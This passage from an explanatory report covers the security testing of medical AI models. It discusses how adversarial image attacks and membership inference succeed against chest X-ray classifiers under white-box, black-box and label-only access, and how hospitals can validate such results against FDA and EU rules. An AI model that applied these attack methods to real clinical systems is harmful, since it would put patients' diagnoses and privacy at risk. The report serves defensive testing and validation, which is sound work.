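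CVSS asks questions that a hospital can answer without predicting anyone's behaviour. The ratings below are rough judgements for two invented products.

| CVSS factor | X-ray altered inside the hospital network | Photograph altered in a patient's own app |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | On the same network | Anywhere with an internet connection |
| Difficulty | High | High, or low if the weights are public |
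| Account needed | Yes, or a hidden device | An ordinary patient account |
| Help needed from a user | None | None |
| State of attack code | Proof of concept | Proof of concept |

The app scores worse mainly because of where its attackers can be. People could still disagree about a rating, but they would be disagreeing about facts they can check, such as whether the supplier has published the model's weights. The scores also need care because CVSS was designed for software in general, and FDA warns manufacturers to think about how much each factor counts. The agency has since qualified instructions from the research organisation MITRE for applying CVSS to medical devices.

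### Putting a white-box result in the file

The FDA's February guidance covers devices that contain AI. It is not legally binding, but US law separately requires security information in applications for devices that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable. The guidance recommends a threat model, a risk assessment and test evidence, with clear links between them. It also recommends that manufacturers assume an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter data passing through it. A supplier therefore can't dismiss low robust accuracy by saying that the X-rays stay behind the hospital's firewall.

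The FDA guidance lists "robustness" among the tests to consider, under malformed and unexpected inputs. The term here covers matters such as whether a damaged file crashes the device, rather than robust accuracy, as machine learning readers may assume. FDA also asks for penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the product, and for details of the testers' independence and the tests' methods, scope and findings.

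FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, addresses adversarial examples more directly, listing model evasion among the threats to such devices, according to National Law Review. The draft was still out for comment in October 2026, according to the security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber, but FDA may ask manufacturers about model evasion anyway. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that FDA has asked dramatically more security questions about AI devices since it issued the draft and recognised AAMI CR515:2025, an industry report on the subject.

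In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Suppliers planning around that date should check it again in case it changes.

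A white-box result contributes most to the exploitability part of such a file. It shows that the weakness and working attack code both exist, which moves one CVSS factor from "unproven" to "proof-of-concept". For products not yet on the market, FDA lets a manufacturer either assume the worst case and add controls or justify a milder rating. The white-box result supports the first option. A manufacturer that wants the milder rating needs black-box results, evidence about preprocessing, or proof that an altered file can't reach the model.

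An entry for the invented pneumonia service might record that testers with the weights of version 3.2 changed its output from "pneumonia" to "normal" on 71 of 80 X-rays by altering each pixel of the original by at most 2 grey levels. It would name the attacks and the threshold. It would also record that the service now rejects unsigned images, and that the testers sent all 80 altered files through the hospital's archive to confirm this. The entry would give an exploitability score before and after the change instead of an attempt rate, along with the harm a patient could suffer if someone stole the signing key.

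## Validating on real patient records and larger cohorts

In the invented file entry for the pneumonia service, the attack succeeded on 71 of 80 X-rays. With so few images, the true success rate could be from 80% to 94% (95% Wilson interval), and that range assumes the 80 X-rays resemble the ones the service reads every day. Testers often use public datasets, which may come from other countries and scanners and contain a different mix of diseases. Even a follow-up study with the real records, larger cohorts and black-box tests that Gabriel and Yusuf ask for could be of little use to a hospital if it tested a different version of the model or counted every error equally.

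### What the follow-up study has to show

A hospital needs to know how often an attacker with realistic access could make its installed product give a harmful answer about its patients. A validation study therefore has to measure attack success on the deployed version with consecutive patients from the intended setting, state the attacker's level of access, and rank errors by the harm they could do.

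Published studies often don't make clear which version of a model they tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) covered 131 studies of 36 commercial products that analyse eye images. Only 27% of the studies reported the model version, and 38% were independent of the manufacturer. Even a version number isn't quite enough to identify what was tested, because the system's output also depends on the threshold, the preprocessing and, for a language model, any instructions and filters the supplier has added.

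Gabriel and Yusuf relate their experiments to Ìyàwó, a decision support system for community health workers at 264 primary health centres in Nigeria's Oyo State. A follow-up there would test Ìyàwó's model on people who come to those centres.

Consecutive patients are all the eligible patients who arrive in a set period, so testers can't choose the cases, and each condition appears in a realistic proportion. The audit's X-ray test set had equal numbers of its three classes. If a clinic's X-rays were 2% COVID-19, 8% other pneumonia and 90% normal, the audit's results for each class would give an accuracy of 79% before the attack and 45% under it, instead of the 89% and 61% on the balanced test set.

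The access level should cover everything the attacker sees and how many queries they can make. Chang and colleagues include access to explanations, which some products provide with their answers and attackers can use to strengthen other attacks. The paired test described earlier measures how much each level matters.

Clinicians should rank the possible errors before anyone sees the results. In this invented example, two attacks each cause 40 errors on the same 100 X-rays, and clinicians have given each kind of error a weight:

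| Error | Weight | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia called normal | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| COVID-19 called other pneumonia | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Normal called pneumonia | 1 | 24 | 10 |
| Errors | | 40 | 40 |
| Weighted errors | | 100 | 240 |

Both attacks have the same success rate, but attack B is 2.4 times as harmful by the clinicians' weights. Other clinicians might choose different weights, so the study should also report the unweighted counts.

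### What written cases leave out

Clinical vignettes contain facts that someone has already selected as relevant. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested 21 language models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case sets out the patient's history, symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results. In a clinic, someone has to ask the questions, order the tests and find the relevant facts among years of notes.

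Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much easier it can be to diagnose a patient from a written case than from the record behind it. They gave language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency admissions to a US hospital and asked them to choose each diagnosis from 50 categories.

| What the model read | Correct, average of four models | Correct, Llama 3.1 8B |
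|---|---|---|
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 39.8% |
| Summary in the style of a benchmark | 39.7% | 34.4% |
| Record from arrival, with earlier medical history | 25.4% | 17.7% |
| Sex and main complaint only | 25.2% | 18.9% |

A language model wrote the benchmark-style summaries from notes that doctors had completed after they knew the diagnosis. The researchers discarded summaries that stated the diagnosis. When they also deleted the remaining diagnostic terms from every version, the gap was still about 15 points. Other clues to the diagnosis remained, such as the word "melena", which means the black stools that can follow bleeding in the gut.

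An emergency doctor might well have asked about the stools, so part of the gap may not come from hindsight. The dataset has no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. On 1,091 other patients from the same dataset, the gap between the summary and the arrival record was 11 points. Zhu and colleagues tested only open models they could run themselves, so the gap could differ for the strongest commercial models.

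Such clues could distort an adversarial test in either direction. They may help the model answer more cases correctly, which gives an attack more answers to overturn, but the remaining clues may also keep an answer correct after an attacker changes one. Comparisons between models may be less affected. Zhu and colleagues also tested six agents that could order examinations. The agents scored 7 points higher on average with the summaries, but their ranking stayed nearly the same.

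*ObGynLongBench* (2026) found a similar drop with Chinese-language pregnancy records from one hospital. Models did well when they received the relevant evidence directly, and worse when they had to use the record of a whole visit or a patient's full history. Conversation with a patient can also lower accuracy. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a February 2026 study in which chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy in the lab, but less than 35% when people presented the scenarios in conversation.

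Tests on real records can also mislead if someone picks the difficult cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) contains 32 real cases that medical professionals chose because each had a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching. The best of seven systems passed 8 cases (25%). This is a useful stress test, but the pass rate doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary patients. All seven systems failed the same eleven cases, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a second model from another company would catch the first one's mistakes.

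### The audit's language experiment

Gabriel and Yusuf wrote 20 vignettes, each in Standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English. Two language models classified them as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, which Zhu and colleagues also tested, and NatLAS, which supports Nigerian languages. Gabriel and Yusuf tested natural variation, such as a health worker typing a patient's words in Pidgin, and didn't search for wording that would fool the models.

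Llama's accuracy fell from 80% in English (16 of 20 cases) to 65% in Pidgin (13 of 20). It gave the same diagnosis in both languages for 17 cases, so the other three all changed from right to wrong.

McNemar's exact test uses only the cases that a model got right in one language and wrong in the other. If Pidgin made no difference to accuracy, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that three tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)³, so p = 0.25. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05, which would take at least six changes if they all went one way. Similar arithmetic works for the other comparisons:

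| Model and language | Correct in English | Correct in the other language | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Pidgin | 16 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama, Yoruba-inflected English | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0.13 |
| NatLAS, Pidgin | 17 | 11 | 7 or 8 | 1 or 2 | 0.07 or 0.11 |
| NatLAS, Yoruba-inflected English | 17 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 0.73 |

Two sets of counts fit the third row because some diagnoses may have changed from one wrong answer to another. None of the four comparisons reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, although Gabriel and Yusuf call the loss of accuracy significant for both models. They propose a "Localisation Paradox" to explain why NatLAS, the model built for Nigeria, lost more accuracy on Pidgin than Llama did. NatLAS lost six correct answers and Llama lost three, and that difference is too small to need a special explanation.

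The mix of cases also matters. Eleven of the 20 patients had COVID-19, so a model that always answered "COVID-19" would score 55%, the same as NatLAS scored on Pidgin.

Language could still be a serious problem, because 20 cases are too few to rule out a large effect. Gabriel and Yusuf put the number of Pidgin speakers at about 120 million. The attempt rate in the earlier risk calculation was unknown and probably very low, but the equivalent figure for language is the share of patients whose notes are in Pidgin, which a clinic can count. A real fall of 15 points would probably harm far more of these patients than a gradient attack would.

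If Pidgin turned 15% of a model's answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, 52 vignettes would have about an 81% chance of producing the six changes needed. Real patients' words would be better evidence than more vignettes by the same authors. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) based their vignettes on 30 real patients and compared English and Polish versions. They also translated cases back into the original language, which helps show whether anything other than the language has changed. In Oyo State, researchers could record what patients say in Pidgin, with consent, and ask bilingual clinicians to write the Standard English versions.

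### How the dataset, labels and metric change the verdict

Testing on real X-rays still requires choosing which ones to include, whose labels to trust and how to score the answers. These choices can reverse a comparison between models. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2023), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier papers. Each used only one chest X-ray dataset, and only five went beyond white-box access.

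They then attacked six networks with the same architecture but different training data, using 25 steps of PGD and changing each pixel by at most one grey level out of 255. Top-1 accuracy is the share of X-rays for which the network's most probable disease matches the top recorded label. Top-3 accuracy is the average overlap between the network's three most probable diseases and the top three recorded labels. The table gives white-box results for three of the networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from PadChest, a Spanish collection.

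| Network's training data | Top-1, NIH images | Top-1, PadChest images | Top-3, NIH images | Top-3, PadChest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 3.3% | 21.4% | 13.9% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 12.1% | 34.9% | 53.6% |
| NIH, PadChest and CheXpert | 4.8% | 8.6% | 32.1% | 37.7% |

On NIH images, the NIH network looks the most robust of the three by top-1 accuracy and the least robust by top-3. On PadChest images, it ranks last on both measures.

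The low percentages may not be entirely due to the attack. Changes computed on one network and transferred to another did about as much damage as white-box attacks. On the network trained on all three datasets, the transferred changes did more damage, leaving a top-1 accuracy of about 2.4%, compared with 4.8% under white-box attacks. Either the changes transferred almost perfectly, or the networks already scored badly on these measures. Readers can't tell which, because the tables of robust accuracy don't include clean images. The labels could also lower the scores. An X-ray with one recorded disease has no second or third disease, so its top-3 score depends partly on how the software breaks ties.

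Ghamizi and colleagues also propose a metric called RISK, which rises when an attack pushes the network towards diseases that rarely occur together with its original answer. When they aimed the attack at such diseases, the NIH network's top-1 accuracy fell to about 3%. Under the same attack, a network trained on the RSNA collection had the lowest mean squared error of the six but a top-1 accuracy of zero, so whether it ranked best or worst depended on the metric.

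RISK is easy to compute, but a mistake isn't necessarily dangerous because it produces a rare combination of diseases. Missing a collapsed lung can kill a patient even if the model reports a disease that often occurs with it. A ranking of mistakes by the hospital's own clinicians is a better guide to danger, and the team should choose that ranking, the dataset and the main metric in advance.

### How many patients to include

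The number of images depends on how precise the answer needs to be. For an accuracy of p and a margin of d on either side, a 95% interval needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent images. At the audit's 62% accuracy, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 362 images and a margin of 2 points takes about 2,263.

Images from the same patient aren't independent, because an attack that works on one will often work on another. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by the design effect:

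1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of images per patient, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same patient. With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5. A margin of error of 2 points then requires about 5,658 images from 1,415 patients. One image from each of 2,263 patients would give the same precision.

Medical datasets often contain many images per patient. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, checked the accuracy of their breast-density models on 11,121 mammograms from 500 patients. If errors on the same patient's mammograms had a correlation of 0.5, the accuracy estimate would be only about as precise as one from 960 independent mammograms. The problem also affects text, since ObGynLongBench found that a model's errors on the same patient were associated. Researchers don't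 always correct for this. *The silent trial* (2022), a paper on software that reads kidney ultrasounds, lists treating repeat scans as independent among its limitations.

If no attack succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 3 divided by the number of independent attempts, which gives 2% after 150 attempts and 0.1% after 3,000.

These numbers apply to the group that the question is about. Suppose the hospital wants to know how often an attack hides pneumonia that the model would otherwise detect. If 8% of its X-rays show pneumonia and the model detects 90% of those without an attack, the hospital needs about 402 patients with pneumonia to get 362 correctly detected cases. To find that many, it needs about 5,000 consecutive patients.

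Adding patients narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct a wrong threat model. With 100,000 independent images, the margin of error around 62% would shrink to 0.3 percentage points, but the figure would still be the accuracy under a one-step attack by someone who has the model's weights. If the most likely attacker is a clinician who can submit images and see only whether the model flags them, a label-only test on 400 patients would be much more useful.

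### Sites, later periods and small groups

Patients at one hospital share scanners, staff and ways of keeping records, so the design effect applies to hospitals too. Even a correlation of 0.01 matters when each site contributes hundreds of patients. At that correlation, 2,263 patients from five hospitals have a design effect of about 5.5 and provide as much information as about 410 independent patients. If 2,250 patients come from 45 clinics, with 50 from each, they provide as much as about 1,510. A supplier that wants a general estimate should therefore add sites before it adds patients at existing sites. A hospital that only wants to estimate its own risk should use its own patients.

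The report should give each site's result as well as the average. If attacks succeed on 5% of patients at one hospital and 60% at another, the average of about 33% is a poor estimate for either hospital.

Testers should also hold back records from a later period, such as the six months after they finish developing the attack. A new scanner or a model update could weaken or strengthen the attack. Testers can run the old attack unchanged on the later records, then develop it again from scratch. If only the redeveloped attack works, the change has delayed attackers without making the model safe.

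A consecutive sample will contain very few patients with rare diseases. If a disease appears in one X-ray in 500, a sample of 5,000 patients will include about ten cases. Testers can add every case of the disease from earlier years and report that group separately, provided they reweight the extra cases before including them in the overall average. Each subgroup also needs a large enough sample. A margin of 5 points for each of four age groups takes about 362 independent patients per group.

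*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that a model's predictions can shift for patients whose earlier records were in its training data, even if their health has since changed. This is an additional problem for hospitals that contributed training data. Removing the training images from the test set doesn't solve it, because the same patients return and have new images taken. The supplier should match patient identities and report results for returning patients separately.

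### When averages hide individuals

An attack that looks weak on average can still be very effective against particular patients. Knolle and colleagues showed this for membership inference, the privacy attack described earlier. They trained 200 models on each of seven datasets of medical images, electrocardiograms and health records, using a random subset of the patients for each model. They then compared the models' confidence about each record when it was in the training data and when it wasn't, which gave every record its own AUC. Each patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, since exposing one record is enough to expose the patient.

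The attack did little better than guessing on average across all records, but it was almost perfect for a few patients. On a set of skin photographs, the share of records scoring at least 0.95 rose from none with a small network to one in ten with a much larger one. Taking each patient's highest score slightly exaggerates the risk for patients with many records. However, the measurement error for a score near 0.5 is only about 0.04, so chance can't explain scores of 0.95.

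Small groups were often overrepresented in the most exposed 1% of records. In a US emergency department dataset, patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common among those records than in the dataset as a whole. In a mammogram dataset, findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common.

Knolle and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of attack follow the same pattern, but testers can check this for evasion attacks. Suppose an attack with a random starting point succeeds in 10% of runs. It might have a 10% chance against every patient, or it might always work on one patient in ten and never on the rest. An attacker who can try 20 times would succeed on about 88% of patients in the first case and 10% in the second. Running the attack once per patient gives the same average in both cases, so testers need to run it many times on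 each image. They should then report how success varies between patients and what the most vulnerable patients have in common, such as a disease or a type of scanner.

### From old records to silent running

A hospital can do most of this work without affecting patient care. It should start with a secure copy of old records, for which testers already know each patient's outcome. They select consecutive patients, measure the model's accuracy on the unaltered data, and then test it on copies altered by attacks at each level of access to the model. If only attackers with the weights succeed, and the hospital is confident that nobody can get the weights, it may decide to stop testing.

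Next, the testers run altered images through the offline copy of the full pipeline described earlier. They insert the images at the point where the threat model places the attacker, then count the wrong flags. The copy should have no connection to the live network, and every altered file should carry an obvious test identity in case someone copies it by mistake.

The last stage is silent running, in which the model processes new patients' data alongside ordinary care but staff don't see its answers. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate clinical models after development, places silent evaluation between external validation and monitoring after deployment. In an adversarial study, the original X-ray goes to the radiologist, and a one-way link sends a copy to a separate server, where the model analyzes both the original and an altered version. Neither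 answer returns to the hospital's systems, so the attack can't affect treatment. This setup measures how often the attack succeeds on current patients' X-rays, with the scanners and software now in use.

*The silent trial* lists what a hospital needs for this stage, including enough suitable patients, people who understand AI, storage for the data and the model, and a clinician who will champion the project. It also shows how hard it can be to establish the right answer, because it counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery, a decision that also depends on the surgeon and the patient's preferences. A tester needs the true diagnosis to rank the errors, though not to count changed outputs. For pneumonia, two radiologists who haven't seen the model's answer could review each X-ray and the patient's later course.

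Silent running can't show whether clinicians would notice a wrong answer, because they never see the model's answers. The hospital would have to measure that separately with archived X-rays, as described earlier.

### Approval, data access and reporting

Studies of written cases often need little ethics review. A US hospital group's review board exempted *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* as research without human participants. A study of real records usually needs approval and either patients' consent or a waiver of consent. Before silent running, the team must also decide what to do if the model detects a serious disease that the clinicians have missed. The team should show the review board how the design keeps altered images out of the live archive.

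Restrictions on patient data can limit which models a study can test. Zhu and colleagues used records that only approved researchers may handle, so they ran every model on their own server and exported only summary statistics. This approach rules out commercial models that run only on the supplier's servers, unless the hospital has an agreement to send patient data there. Researchers should also protect any surrogate models they train on patient records, since Knolle and colleagues' results suggest that a model can reveal whose records it was trained on.

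Reporting guidelines help authors include the details that readers need. STROBE covers observational studies, STARD covers diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models. These guidelines focus on ordinary performance, so an adversarial study should also report the threat model, the query budget, ε in the units of the original image and the exact attacks used.

Researchers should also register the main attack, metric and error weights before running the study. Zhu and colleagues recorded a decision rule before each of their main tests, and their experience shows both the value and the limits of doing so. Their most important result came from an exploratory analysis, so they registered a second test and repeated it on other patients. One of their earlier registered metrics had missed a 13-percentage-point difference in accuracy because it compared probabilities from two classifiers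 with different calibration. They reported that test as unsupported and gave the accuracy difference as a secondary result.

### Results that would change the estimate

Suppose a white-box test fooled a model on 40% of the X-rays that it had classified correctly, and a hospital has been using 40% as its estimate of how often a real attack would succeed. These results from a follow-up study should affect that estimate as follows:

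| Result of the follow-up | Effect on the 40% |
|---|---|
| Cropping or replacing images fools the product on 70% of patients | Raise it for anyone who can alter images in those ways |
| A stronger white-box attack succeeds on 90% | Raise it for attackers who could get the weights |
| Attacks succeed on 85% of patients with one rare disease | Raise it for those patients |
| Several well-tested black-box attacks succeed on 3% within the query limit | Lower it for attackers without the weights |
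| Only 10% of altered images survive the full pipeline, even when the attack allows for it | Lower it for attackers who act before the pipeline |
| Twenty times as many images from the same dataset give 40% again | Leave it unchanged, with a narrower interval |
| Most of the errors confuse diseases that have the same treatment | Leave it unchanged, but lower the expected harm |
| The product makes many mistakes on notes in Pidgin | Leave it unchanged, and treat the mistakes as a separate risk |
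| Nobody attacks the product during six months of silent running | Leave it unchanged |

The last result isn't much evidence about the attempt rate either. While the model runs silently, its answers don't affect anyone's care or payment, so an attacker has little reason to attack it.
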